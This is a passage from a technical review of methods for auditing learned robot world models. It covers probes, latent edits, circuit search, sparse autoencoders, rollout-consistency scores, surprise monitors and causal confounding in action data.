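| Within 7 patches in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 steps in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Joseph and colleagues conclude that judging direction and detecting impossible events both depend on local attention. The two abilities may share only part of this mechanism. Blocking temporal attention reduced the detection of impossible events to about chance but left direction fairly readable. The combined block nearly eliminated direction but left some ability to detect impossible events.

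Their edits show that a single direction in the model's activity may not capture everything it encodes about a variable. They trained a probe for the ball's direction of motion, removed the part of the activity it used, and trained another on what remained, repeating this for 25 probes until no more information about the motion could be read. They then edited the activity for 103 test videos to make every ball appear to move at 90 degrees, and checked the result with a separate probe trained only on test videos. The average error from the target was 82.9 degrees before the edit. It stayed above 50 degrees when they edited with one to five probes, and fell to 11.9 with 20. Each probe has two outputs, one for the sine and one for the cosine, so the 20-probe edit changed up to 40 of the 1,024 dimensions.

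If an auditor shifts a latent state along one probe's direction and nothing happens, the model may still use the quantity, taking it from other dimensions. Researchers can often steer a language model along a single direction, but that doesn't carry over to V-JEPA 2. Joseph and colleagues measured their result in the same layer they had edited, so the experiment shows how widely the encoder spreads the direction of motion across dimensions, but doesn't establish that a predicted future would follow the edit.

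Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, reports that a single direction is enough to change whether a smaller encoder, VideoMAE, treats an event as possible. A probe at layer 5 distinguished possible from impossible videos with 70.1% accuracy. Alam added the probe's own weight vector, scaled to length $\alpha$, to the activity of every patch. At $\alpha = 5$ the probe classified every test video as impossible, and at $\alpha = -5$ every one as possible. But the same probe scored the outcome, and

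$$w^\top\Big(z + \alpha\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\Big) + b = (w^\top z + b) + \alpha\lVert w\rVert$$

A large enough shift changes the probe's output regardless of what the network has learned. Alam also found that edits in layers 6 to 11 had no effect and took this as evidence that the network represents physics in earlier layers. But the probe reads layer 5, and later layers don't feed back into it, so those edits could not have had an effect.

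### Following an edit through a rollout

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether an edit can redirect a whole rollout. Their simulation contains two discs that bounce off each other and off the walls. The world model is recurrent. At each step, it updates a memory made up of 192 numbers. Its training data included ordinary trajectories and copies in which the researchers had changed a disc's velocity.

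The researchers compared the memory in each pair of trajectories and found directions that corresponded to a change of velocity. They needed at least four directions to meet their criteria. A fixed formula uses the current positions and velocities and the requested change to calculate how much to add along each direction. The researchers edited the memory once, then ran the model for 12 steps without new observations or further corrections, and the rollout followed the altered velocity.

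In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) tracked the edit over time by subtracting the unedited memory from the edited one at each step and measuring how much of the difference still lay in the original four directions. After one step, the median share of the difference's squared length in those directions was between 0.8% and 13.7% in three trained models. Four random directions out of 192 would capture about 2%. An auditor still monitoring the original directions would therefore have missed most of the edit after one step.

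The edit had moved into other directions in an orderly way. For a small change $\delta_0$ to the memory, the change $k$ steps later is approximately

$$\delta_k \approx J_{k-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\,\delta_0$$

where each $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the memory at one step alter the memory at the next. Chen and Liu carried the four original directions forward with these matrices. The resulting directions captured 87% to 97% of the difference after one step and 88% to 98% after twelve.

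They also restarted the model with the edit that this formula predicted in place of the real one. Across nine models and two types of scene, the restarted rollouts kept 74% to 103% of the original edit's improvement, where 100% means coming as close to the correct altered future as the original edit did. Three models with a different recurrent design, an LSTM, kept 89% to 99%. But for the LSTM, the researchers took the initial edit from the memory of the correct altered trajectory, so that result shows how an edit propagates but not whether anyone could have designed it in advance.

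In an audit, a probe trained on one step of a rollout may therefore not work on the next. Training probes at several depths of the rollout, or reading every step through the same decoder, would avoid mistaking a change in how the model represents information for a loss of that information.

Chen and Liu also worked backwards from the predicted future to the memory. They stacked the predicted positions and velocities for the next eight steps into a list of 64 numbers, $G(z)$, and calculated its Jacobian

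$$R = \frac{\partial G}{\partial z}$$

which estimates how any small change to the memory alters those predictions. An auditor could use such a matrix to find the latent directions on which a forecast of the cup depends, provided that a decoder or probe can express the forecast as numbers. To test it, the researchers made small shifts in 52 directions and ranked them by their effect on the rollout. The matrix predicted the ranking almost perfectly, with rank correlations above 0.999.

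It did much worse with the full edit, which was ten times as large as those shifts. The median error in the predicted effect ranged from 19% to 116% of the actual effect, and in every model the error was larger when the edit changed a collision. Whether an arm knocks over a cup also depends on contact, so an auditor should run large edits through the model rather than extrapolate from small ones.

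These experiments are more controlled than most audits would be. The model receives positions and velocities instead of images, the rollouts contain no actions, and the training data included altered trajectories like those in the test. A model trained on ordinary robot recordings may not respond to edits as predictably.

### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

An experimenter can also intervene on the network's parameters. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, used gradients to search a DreamerV3 agent for the smallest circuit, or subset of parameters, that still performs the agent's task. Circuits with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters kept full task performance. They emerged early in training, and removing all the other parameters improved agents that had not finished training.

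Sobotka then used the circuits to guide changes to the agent's parameters, and these edits changed its behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. This is more direct evidence that the agent uses the circuits than a probe score would be, because the edits were judged by what the agent did. But a search for circuits that preserve full task performance can miss some of what the agent anticipates. If knocking over a cup doesn't reduce the reward, the search can discard the parameters that predict its fall, and the circuit will still count as complete. An auditor who wants to find the agent's expectations would have to look for a circuit that also preserves its predictions.

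### One set of tools for many models

Most of these studies needed custom code, because recurrent models, token models and JEPAs store their internal states differently. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldModelLens, open-source software that gives such models a common interface. To connect a model, a developer writes four functions that encode an observation, advance the latent state, supply an initial state and draw a sample when the latent state is random. The decoder, reward prediction, episode-end prediction, policy and value function are optional, so a developer can leave out the reward functions for a model that has no reward.

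WorldModelLens stores a model's internal activity by name and time step, including during imagined rollouts. An auditor could save the rollout in which the arm pushes the block, overwrite the latent state at step 3, and replay the rest to see how the prediction changes. The software also includes probes and a measure of surprise, the same divergence used in Dreamer's loss.

Another built-in method, activation patching, needs no probe direction. The auditor runs the model on an image with a cup in the arm's path and again on the same image without the cup. Then the auditor copies one piece of activity from the run with the cup into the run without it. If $m$ measures how strongly the model predicts a collision, the share of the prediction that returns is

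$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{without cup}}}{m_{\text{with cup}} - m_{\text{without cup}}}$$

A value near 1 means that the copied activity is enough to restore the forecast of a collision.

The full demonstration covers only I-JEPA, a model that predicts the encodings of hidden patches in still images. I-JEPA takes no actions, so the demonstration doesn't test the replay of an edited robot rollout. The demonstration compared the patches that received the most attention with those that most influenced the model's prediction, according to a gradient-based measure. In three of the four layers, the two rankings didn't reliably agree. So Zhang's observation that certain attention heads in IRIS focus on particular regions of the screen doesn't by itself establish that those regions drive the predictions.

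Challagundla and colleagues list connections for nine models, including three versions of Dreamer, IRIS and TD-MPC2, but describe the software as an alpha release. Some connections use a reimplementation instead of the published weights, so an auditor has to check which model is running. In provisional measurements, having the software ready to record slowed each step by about 12%, and recording everything made each step take 6.7 times as long. A continuous monitor would therefore have to select what to save.

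### Finding quantities that nobody named

A probe for the cup's tilt measures only tilt, so it can't show that the arm will hit a lamp. Most of the edits above also start from a quantity someone chose. Sparse autoencoders reduce the need to choose one in advance.

A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a latent state by way of a much longer list of numbers, its *features*, most of which must be zero. In a common version,

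$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_e z)\big), \qquad \hat z = W_d f$$

where TopK keeps only the $k$ largest numbers, ReLU sets any negative ones to zero, and training makes $\hat z$ as close to $z$ as possible. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), a study of driving models, explains the motivation. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so a single latent number mixes unrelated things, and a longer, sparse list can pull them apart. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) trains autoencoders of this type on the internal activity of robot models, including world-action models. Neither method needs labels for the features.

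*LpWM* (2026) builds sparsity into a JEPA world model, so there is no need to fit an autoencoder afterwards. The set of active features indicates which regime the dynamics are in, and their sizes describe the continuous state within it. Sparsity also made planning easier for some small transition models, with success rates on Push-T up to 57% higher than LeWorldModel's. An auditor could check which features switch on when the situation changes, without deciding beforehand which changes to look for.

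Someone still has to work out what each feature represents, usually by looking at the recordings that activate it most. This means recognising a quantity afterwards instead of naming it in advance, which is easier for a feature that responds to cups than for one that responds to a particular combination of speed and contact. A quantity may also have no feature of its own. V-JEPA 2 represents the direction of motion across dozens of dimensions, so an autoencoder could divide it among many features that each cover a narrow range of angles.

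Like a world model trained by reconstruction, an autoencoder can omit a cup that contributes little to its loss. If the recordings contain no falling cups, the autoencoder has no examples to learn a feature for a fall from. Not finding that feature is therefore weak evidence that the world model can't predict a fall.

Once an autoencoder has found a feature, the auditor can edit it without a label. The matching column of $W_d$ gives the feature's direction in the latent space, so the auditor can shift the latent state in that direction, continue the rollout and see what changes. If strengthening the feature makes the cup tip over in the rollout, the auditor may recognise what the feature represents, even if they couldn't tell from the recordings.

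## Measuring whether the predictions come true

Probes and edits may show that a world model represents the cup and uses that information, but its forecast of the cup can still be wrong. To check the forecast, an auditor has to let the robot act and compare the model's prediction with what the camera then records. The forecast is a latent state and the recording is a series of images, so the auditor first has to convert them to the same form.

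### What counts as a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider express their standard of faithfulness as two conditions. Let $f(s,a)$ be the true state that follows state $s$ after action $a$. Let $r(s)$ be the latent state that the encoder infers when the true state is $s$, and let $\hat f$ be the transition model. The conditions are:

- $\hat f(r(s),a) = r(f(s,a))$ for every state and action, so that predicting agrees with acting and then encoding.
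- $r(s) \neq r(s')$ whenever $s \neq s'$. Different states never share a latent state.

Suppose the latent state stores twice the block's position in centimetres, and the block is at 3 centimetres. A push moves it 4 centimetres, to 7, which the encoder stores as 14. The transition model starts from 6, so it must add 8 to reach 14. If it adds only 6, it reaches 12, which represents a block at 6 centimetres, and the first condition fails. The factor of two causes no error as long as the encoder and the transition model both use it.

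The second condition matters because a model can meet the first one by leaving things out. If the cup never affects the block, a model whose encoder ignores the cup can still perfectly predict everything it represents. A model with a fully collapsed encoder also meets the first condition.

### Latent rollout consistency

Nobody can check every state and action, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure the first condition on recorded episodes. They encode the start of an episode and roll the model forward $H$ steps with the recorded actions, but without any new images. Then they encode what the camera actually recorded up to step $H$ and compare the two latent states. The score, latent rollout consistency (LRC), is the R-squared between them. It weights each latent number by its variance, which for $N$ episodes reduces to

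$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{e=1}^{N}\lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H}\rVert^2}{\sum_{e=1}^{N}\lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H\rVert^2}$$

where $\hat z_{e,H}$ is the prediction for episode $e$, $z_{e,H}$ is the encoding of what happened, and $\bar z_H$ is the average of those encodings. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon. A model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0%.

An auditor can compute LRC without knowing the true state, so it also works on ordinary robot recordings. The drawback is that the model's own encoder supplies the answers treated as correct. A nearly collapsed encoder that keeps only one slow, predictable quantity, such as the room's brightness, can score close to 100%. A fact that the encoder leaves out can't lower the score.

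Mispredicting a fact that the encoder keeps may also barely lower the LRC score. If the cup accounts for 2% of the variance in the latent states, a model that always guesses the average for the cup but predicts everything else perfectly still scores 98%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore report LRC together with probes that try to recover the true state. Good probe scores support the second condition but don't prove it.

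### Three agents on three simple tasks

The experiments covered two agents trained with reward, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, and the reward-free LeWorldModel. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright, and three numbers describe the full state. CartPole adds a moving cart and needs five numbers. Reacher, a two-joint arm, needs six. Each model trained on every task from camera images and, separately, from the simulator's true state, with four random seeds for each input type.

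The evaluation set held 1,000 episodes per task, each 100 steps long. A random policy generated them by applying smoothly varying forces with occasional strong bursts, so that they would cover many states. This gave LeWorldModel some advantage, because half of its 2,000 training episodes came from the same random policy. The other half came from a trained TD-MPC2 agent. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own experience, which presumably contained more skilled behaviour and less erratic movement.

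The two reward-trained agents could still earn high rewards when their rollouts were poor. The clearest figures come from CartPole, where the researchers also tried giving the image-based models the true velocities. These are the LRC scores after 10 steps:

| Model | True state as input | Images as input | Images plus true velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
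| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

With images as input, LeWorldModel made by far the best short forecasts, but it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it received the true state. It has no policy that could compensate for a bad rollout, and swinging up the pole takes longer than its forecasts stay accurate. The planner also had extra help from simulator labels. Distance to the goal in latent space worked poorly as a score, so the researchers used the labels to train a network that turns predicted latent states into physical ones, and scored those.

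Decoding the rollouts into physical quantities showed that, in CartPole, the predictions of all three image-based models diverged from the true path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Errors were largest where the cart or pole moved fastest. If that pattern holds for other objects, a forecast of a cup's motion would be least reliable while the cup is tipping over.

Velocity seems to be a large part of the problem. The researchers compared each probe's error with that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Position errors were mostly between 0% and 7% of the control's, and velocity errors between 3% and 22%. When they cut the input from three frames to one, the velocity errors for TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel rose to about 130% of the control's.

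Supplying the true velocities reduced that error to 1–2% and improved both models' rollouts, although the models received them only at the start of each test rollout. DreamerV3 did not benefit, perhaps because the velocities reached the part that interprets observations but not the part that predicts. LeWorldModel's reward rose only from 151 to 178.

Missing information can't explain every failure. The researchers also gave LeWorldModel the complete CartPole state after scrambling it with a fixed, reversible function. The agent could still solve the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two, even though its input determined the state exactly.

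These tasks have no randomness, few moving parts and a single agent, and three model families are a small sample. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model. These results don't show how often that assumption fails in larger systems. In a random world, even a perfect model would score below 100%, because it can't predict the result of a coin flip.

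### Faults that a probe can't find

In the noisy-simulator test, probes for the state kept a perfect score while rollouts and reward got worse. Two other versions of the test help interpret a low LRC. All three versions used CartPole and a planner that compared 50 random action sequences.

In the second version, the planner worked with scrambled coordinates. A linear probe did badly even without added noise, while a nonlinear probe stayed perfect at every noise level. Neither probe's accuracy tracked the damage to the predictions, but LRC did, and reward fell with it.

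The third version kept the simulator exact and put the noise in the encoder. Probes still recovered the state well, and reward could stay high while LRC collapsed. A small error in the starting state grows over a long rollout, but a planner that gets a new observation after every action can correct for it. A low LRC is therefore a reason to distrust the rollout as a forecast, but it doesn't show that the agent will fail, or whether the error comes from the encoder or the transition model.

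### world2vec

A constructive reply appeared in October 2026. Two of the four people behind *world2vec* also wrote the critique, so the group that proposed LRC also built the model that scores best on it. world2vec differs from LeWorldModel mainly in its transition model. Instead of predicting the next latent state outright, it predicts a rate of change and adds it to the present state:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = \hat z_t + \Delta t\,\hat f(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

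It also trains on long rollouts, adding up the prediction errors over 10 to 40 steps. If an error grows by 10% with every step, an error of 1 becomes about 6.7 after 20 steps, but single-step training would count only the initial error of 1. In CartPole, extending the training rollout from one step to 20 raised the one-second LRC from 0% to 86.4% in the version that uses LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty. Another version prevents collapse contrastively, by learning to place a predicted state closer to the true future state than to unrelated states.

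The researchers added a second score that collapse can't inflate. The model has to pick out the encoding of the true future from a set that also contains 512 wrong ones. If all encodings look alike, it can only guess, and it will be right about 0.2% of the time. The first two columns of results average this retrieval score and the one-second LRC over the three tasks, and the rewards are out of 1,000:

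| Model | LRC | Retrieval | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52% | 53% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 16% | 12% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWorldModel | 0% | 2% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec, Gaussian penalty | 96% | 68% | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| world2vec, contrastive | 98% | 71% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

LeWorldModel looks worse here than on its own benchmark. With goals 25 steps away in Reacher, as in the original tests, it succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 86% for both versions of world2vec. With goals 200 steps away, LeWorldModel succeeded in 53% of trials and the contrastive version of world2vec in 80%. The longer training rollouts seem to help most when the goal is far away.

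CartPole from images, which remains unsolved without reward, shows why LRC needs a second measurement. The final version with the Gaussian penalty had an LRC of 88.9% on this task, but a nonlinear probe recovered the physical state with an R-squared of only 0.39, and retrieval accuracy was 37%. The model predicted its own latent states well even though they were missing much of the physical state.

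The transition model can also be a short equation, which would make it easier to inspect. One study tested this on 71 chaotic systems, with no images or actions, and shows the learned equations next to the true ones for one system. Translating the learned coordinates into physical ones required the true states, so an auditor of a real robot would still need labelled measurements.

### Surprise, during the run

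LRC is an average over recorded episodes. To check a model while the robot is working, an overseer can measure *surprise*, a number that grows as a new observation departs from the model's prediction, at every step. Challagundla and colleagues measure it with the divergence term in Dreamer's loss, which compares the latent state inferred after an image with the one predicted before it.

Suppose the model gives the cup a 95% chance of standing and a 5% chance of lying on its side. If the new image raises the inferred chance of a fall to 99%, the surprise is

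$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.05} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.95} \approx 2.9$$

If the image instead makes the model 99% sure that the cup is standing, the surprise is only about 0.02. For a JEPA that doesn't output probabilities, researchers measure surprise as the distance between the predicted encoding and the encoding of the new image.

Developmental psychologists use a related idea to study infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible to them. In a violation-of-expectation test for a video model, the researcher shows the model two nearly identical videos, one of which shows something physically impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The model passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible video, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

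*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on V-JEPA, which scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Untrained networks scored near chance, and VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly higher. For every model and property, the researchers used the length of past video that gave the best result, so the scores reflect favourable settings.

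Accuracy varies widely between physical rules, which the averages don't show. On the GRASP benchmark, a smaller version of V-JEPA scored 98% on whether an object has enough support, against 58% for untrained networks. On solidity and collisions, it was not significantly better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the low frame rate is responsible. A high average score would do little to reassure an overseer worried about collisions, such as an arm hitting a cup.

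### What drives the prediction error

Researchers using a matched pair know that one of the two videos is impossible, but a monitor observes only one course of events and has to decide whether the surprise is high enough for an alarm. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested whether V-JEPA 2's prediction error can support that decision.

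In the rendered videos, a ball fell towards either a solid platform or an opening. In half of them it stopped at the height of the platform, and in the other half it kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the opening, while falling further is impossible at the platform and normal over the opening. The model's average error was higher for stopping in both settings. Over the opening, this made the model look as if it had detected the violation, but on the platform it meant that the normal event had the higher error.

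The researchers then chose an alarm threshold on 24 separate scene configurations and applied it to 256 new ones. Accuracy averaged 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing, and was 80.7% over the opening and 27.1% on the platform. The alarm went off for about 69% of the normal videos, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform.

Appearance also affected the error. In realistic-looking clips of objects colliding, repeating a single frame usually produced a higher error than the original video, even though nothing moved. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error. The encoder in this second experiment had access to the frames it was supposed to predict, so the results reflect a common way of computing the score, not pure forecasting.

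Models that take actions as input gave more encouraging results. When Hristov and colleagues kept the observed outcome but replaced the true action with a wrong one, the error rose for LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and a related model, JEPA-WM. But in one comparison, a colour change raised DINO-WM's error about 16 times as much as a wrong action did, even though both changes altered the image by a similar amount.

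Maes and colleagues reported that suddenly moving an object to a random place raised LeWorldModel's surprise significantly in all three of their environments, while changing an object's colour did not. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) repeated the comparison with 100 events per task and found a less clear separation. In LeWorldModel, a sudden move caused only 1.3 times as much surprise as a colour change in Two-Room, 2.5 times as much in Push-T and 1.9 times as much in the cube task. The ratios for Fork-JEPA, the paper's own model, were 7.5, 3.4 and 3.0. The difference therefore depends heavily on the model and the scene, so a monitor would need testing with the particular model and scene.

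A correct verdict can also come from prediction errors in the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches where the possible and impossible videos differ, then compared the error in those patches with the error over the whole frame. For a small V-JEPA trained on video from cameras worn by young children, the two methods gave different verdicts on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). Only the local score was correct in 24 of these pairs, and only the whole-frame score was correct in the other 19, where errors elsewhere in the picture had produced the right answer.

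That disagreement comes from an early stage of training, when the model was right on fewer than half of the pairs by either method. By the end of training, the methods agreed on about 89% of pairs. Agreement was equally high before training started, so it is weak evidence of accuracy. Still, an auditor can see from a picture of the errors whether they lie on the cup or on a shadow behind it, which isn't possible from a single number.

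The differences in average error may also be small. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) plotted the surprise of several V-JEPA models frame by frame and found nearly the same curve for the possible and the impossible video in each example pair. When the curves are that close, noise can determine which average is higher.

### Surprise comes after the event

Surprise is calculated from the image of what happened, so it can't prevent the event that causes it, such as the cup tipping over. A rise in surprise can still be used to stop the robot before the next push, which is useful when an early mistake would lead to worse ones. It also identifies situations in which the model's forecasts have been wrong, so an overseer can trust them less there.

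Low surprise is harder to interpret. If the cup falls and surprise stays near zero, the model may have correctly predicted that the push would knock the cup over, and the robot pushed anyway. Or the latent state may not represent the cup, so the fall didn't change it. A monitor that reacts only to high surprise would miss both cases, and the first should worry an overseer far more than a forecasting error would.

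To tell whether the model anticipated the cup's fall, the auditor can check whether the fall appears in the rollout logged before the push, using a readout that has been shown to detect the cup. Surprise also tests only the prediction for the action the robot took, so it can't be used to check what the model predicted for the gentler push that the planner rejected.

### Testing one component at a time

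*Same World, Different Knowledge* (Min, Li and colleagues, September 2026) showed that when an audit finds an inaccurate component, retesting that component after a repair can favour the wrong repair. The simulated drone in the study plans its flight with a model of its own motion, which learned to predict the drone's state without reward.

The drone has no wind sensor, so a separate network estimates the wind from recent motion and passes the estimate to the prediction model. Both use the same two calibration values, the drone's mass and the strength of its thrust. The researchers gave the wind estimator values that were off by 10%, then tried to make it more robust by retraining it with random errors in these values. They flew both versions through 100 scenes with obstacles and strong wind, averaging over three training runs:

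| Where the calibration error enters | Success with original estimator | Success with retrained estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67% | 57% |
| Wind estimator only | 49% | 56% |
| Wind estimator and prediction model | 67% | 56% |

On a real drone, one faulty calibration would normally affect both components, and in that case the original wind estimator does better than the retrained version by 11 percentage points. An engineer who tested the wind estimator alone would instead choose the retrained version.

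The original estimator does well because two errors cancel. Suppose thrust accelerates the drone by 2.5 metres per second squared and the wind slows it by 0.5, so the measured acceleration is 2. With the wrong calibration, the estimator calculates a thrust acceleration of 3 and attributes the difference of 1 to wind. If the prediction model uses the same wrong calibration, it calculates $3 - 1 = 2$, which is correct. If it uses the right calibration, it calculates $2.5 - 1 = 1.5$, which is too low. The retrained estimator depends less on the calibration values, so its wind estimate offsets less of their error.

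When both errors cancel, the predicted acceleration is right, but an overseer who reads the wind estimate would see twice the real wind. A readout of one quantity can therefore be wrong while the forecast that depends on it is accurate. The study confirmed this cancellation for the acceleration at a single moment but found no clear reduction in error over the full one-second rollout, so the example only partly explains the flight results.

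The same experiments also showed that average accuracy and success can be only loosely connected. With correct inputs, four prediction models had typical position errors of 2.6 to 32.8 centimetres after one second, yet each completed 68 or 69 of the 100 scenes. With a calibration error in one direction, one of these models had a typical prediction error of 75 centimetres and succeeded 17 times. With the opposite calibration error, its typical prediction error was smaller, at 61 centimetres, but it succeeded only 8 times.

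These results come from one simulated drone, and they depend on the direction of the fault. When the researchers reversed the sign of the calibration error, they could not detect a reliable difference between the two wind estimators. But shared inputs are common in robots. If a robot plans towards a goal image, a shifted camera can change both the live picture and a goal picture taken afterwards. A test that shifts only the live picture would then measure a fault the robot may never have.

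## What observation alone cannot teach about the effects of actions

Recordings of a robot's actions may not show whether a gentler push would have left the cup standing. The robot may never have tried a gentler push, or may have tried one only in circumstances that differed in some way the camera didn't capture.

### Two worlds with the same record

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of worlds that nobody could tell apart by watching. In terms of the block example, a robot can make three pushes. Push A never gets the block to its outline, push C always does, and push B does so with probability $p$. The robot's world model predicts that all three always fail, which is right for push A but wrong for push C, and wrong for push B whenever $p > 0$. Its planner compares only A and B and picks A when they tie, so the robot makes push A and fails every time, whatever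 $p$ is.

Suppose an engineer wants to know what to repair. If $p = 1$, an accurate world model would be enough, because the planner would switch to B and always succeed. If $p = 0$, an accurate model would change nothing, because the planner never considers C. The record is identical in both cases, so the engineer can do no better than chance at choosing between the two explanations, even after infinitely many episodes and with full knowledge of the model and the planner. Repeated trials of push B would show which explanation is right.

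Zhu and colleagues tested this with 400 paired constructions in small simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions. The worlds in each pair shared a learned model and a passive record but differed in the effect of one action that the record didn't contain. From the passive record alone, they attributed failures correctly 50.25% of the time, about the rate for guessing. They then added audit queries, which try a chosen action in a chosen state and record what follows. With the largest query budget, accuracy reached 100%, and the average error in the estimated effect of the faulty model fell from 0.090 to 0.019.

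An audit needs more trials when the actions' success rates differ only slightly. Suppose push B succeeds in either 60% or 40% of trials, and the push it would replace succeeds in 50%. According to a lower bound in the paper, an audit that accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction needs at least 17 trials to tell which rate is B's. If the two possibilities are 51% and 49%, it needs at least 1,657, because the minimum grows with the inverse square of the difference.

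The paper's remedy is to approve a change of action only if

$$S - B - \xi > 0$$

where $S$ is the advantage that the model predicts, $B$ is a bound on the model's error for this comparison, and $\xi$ allows for the limited number of rollouts. Over 11,520 simulated requests, this rule cut harmful changes from 5.10% to 0.30%. With small query budgets it could also end up approving nothing. The audit behind the bound samples every action in every state, which is feasible with 16 states but not with camera images.

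### A hidden cause

Trying every action is still not enough if something unrecorded influenced when each one was used. Suppose a person steers the arm past an opaque cup and sometimes brushes against it. The operator knows whether the cup is full, but the camera can't see inside. To avoid spilling, the operator usually moves slowly when the cup is full and quickly when it is empty. A full cup is heavy and stays upright 90% of the time, an empty one 10%, and speed makes no difference. A thousand recordings might look like this:

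| | Slow pushes | Cup stays upright | Fast pushes | Cup stays upright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cup | 450 | 405 | 50 | 45 |
| Empty cup | 50 | 5 | 450 | 45 |
| All recordings | 500 | 410 (82%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

A model trained on these recordings learns that the cup survives 82% of slow pushes and 18% of fast ones. New recordings of the same operator would confirm both figures. But if the robot itself chooses the speed without knowing the cup's weight, and half of all cups are full, the probability is

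$$P(\text{upright} \mid do(\text{slow})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

and the result for fast pushes is the same. The notation $do(\text{slow})$ means that someone sets the speed regardless of the weight. An overseer who read the model's forecasts would order slow pushes and wrongly believe that the cup was now safer.

More recordings of the same operator wouldn't correct the error. Choosing the speed by coin toss would correct it, because weight and speed would then be unrelated. Putting a scale under the cup would also work, since the model could then compare slow and fast pushes of cups with the same weight. Data collected by people steering a robot by remote control can have this problem whenever the operator notices something that the robot's sensors miss.

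### When action data are enough

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, prove that a JEPA can recover the causal variables of its surroundings if the actions in its data vary them enough. The Gaussian theorem for LeJEPA leaves the variables mixed by a rotation. Under the new theorem, each latent number corresponds to exactly one true variable, possibly on a stretched or reversed scale. For $d$ variables, it assumes the following:

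- Each image fully determines the state, through a smooth and invertible function.
- Each variable's next value depends on the previous state, the action and its own random noise. The noise terms are independent of one another, of the previous state and of the action.
- There are at least $2d+1$ actions that change the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways.
- The encoder has $d$ outputs, and training reaches the exact optimum of an objective that rewards accurate prediction and widely spread encodings.

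The condition on actions is stricter than it sounds. The proof describes each action by two numbers per variable, the slope and the curvature of the log-probability of the variable's next value. If the noise is Gaussian with mean $f_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, these are

$$-\frac{s_i - f_i}{\sigma_i^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The theorem requires the differences between actions to form an invertible matrix, so the pushes must change both where the block goes and how predictable its motion is. If different pushes send the block to different places but always with the same scatter, the curvature never changes, so half of the matrix's rows are zero and it can't be inverted. Changing only the scatter doesn't work either, because the slope and the curvature then change in proportion. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a model to recover the variables.

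Liu and colleagues built A-JEPA on this principle and measured how closely each latent number followed its matching variable, using the average rank correlation. In simulations, the correlation rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty. It fell when actions changed only the mean or only the variance. Working out which variables influence which was harder, and the best settings reached an F1 score of about 0.70, where 1 means the model found every true link and no false ones.

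The image experiments also show that a good probe score can reveal little about causal structure. In a cube-moving task, PLDM kept almost all the information about the state but mixed the variables. A nonlinear decoder recovered the state with an R-squared of 0.989, but the average correlation between individual latent numbers and variables was only 0.485.

The theorem doesn't cover the cup with the hidden weight. The weight affects the outcome and the image doesn't show it, so the first assumption fails. When Liu and colleagues removed some of the observed coordinates in simulation, the correlation dropped from 0.96 to 0.53.

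### Training on paired interventions

A simulator makes it possible to try two actions in exactly the same situation. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, save the simulator's complete state, including its random numbers, and run it once with an action $a$ and once with a reference action $\varnothing$, usually doing nothing. They then train the model to predict the difference between the two latent futures:

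$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (\hat z^{\,a} - \hat z^{\,\varnothing}) - (z^{a} - z^{\varnothing}) \big\rVert^2$$

Both runs with the cup would start with the same weight. Slow and fast pushes would have the same result every time, so the model could learn that push speed makes no difference without ever learning the weight.

Resani and Shi compared their method with a control that received the same extra runs as separate training examples, since the added data alone might bring much of the benefit. When they fine-tuned LeWorldModel on Push-T, their loss lowered the error in predicted effects by 28.4% relative to the control, measured as distance in each model's own latent space. On 5,000 new pairs with actions drawn from expert behaviour, the latent error was 11.2% lower. But when they converted the predictions into block displacement and looked only at pairs in which the action moved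 the block, the error was 3% higher. After training on natural expert action sequences, the physical error was 13.5% lower on test sequences of the same kind.

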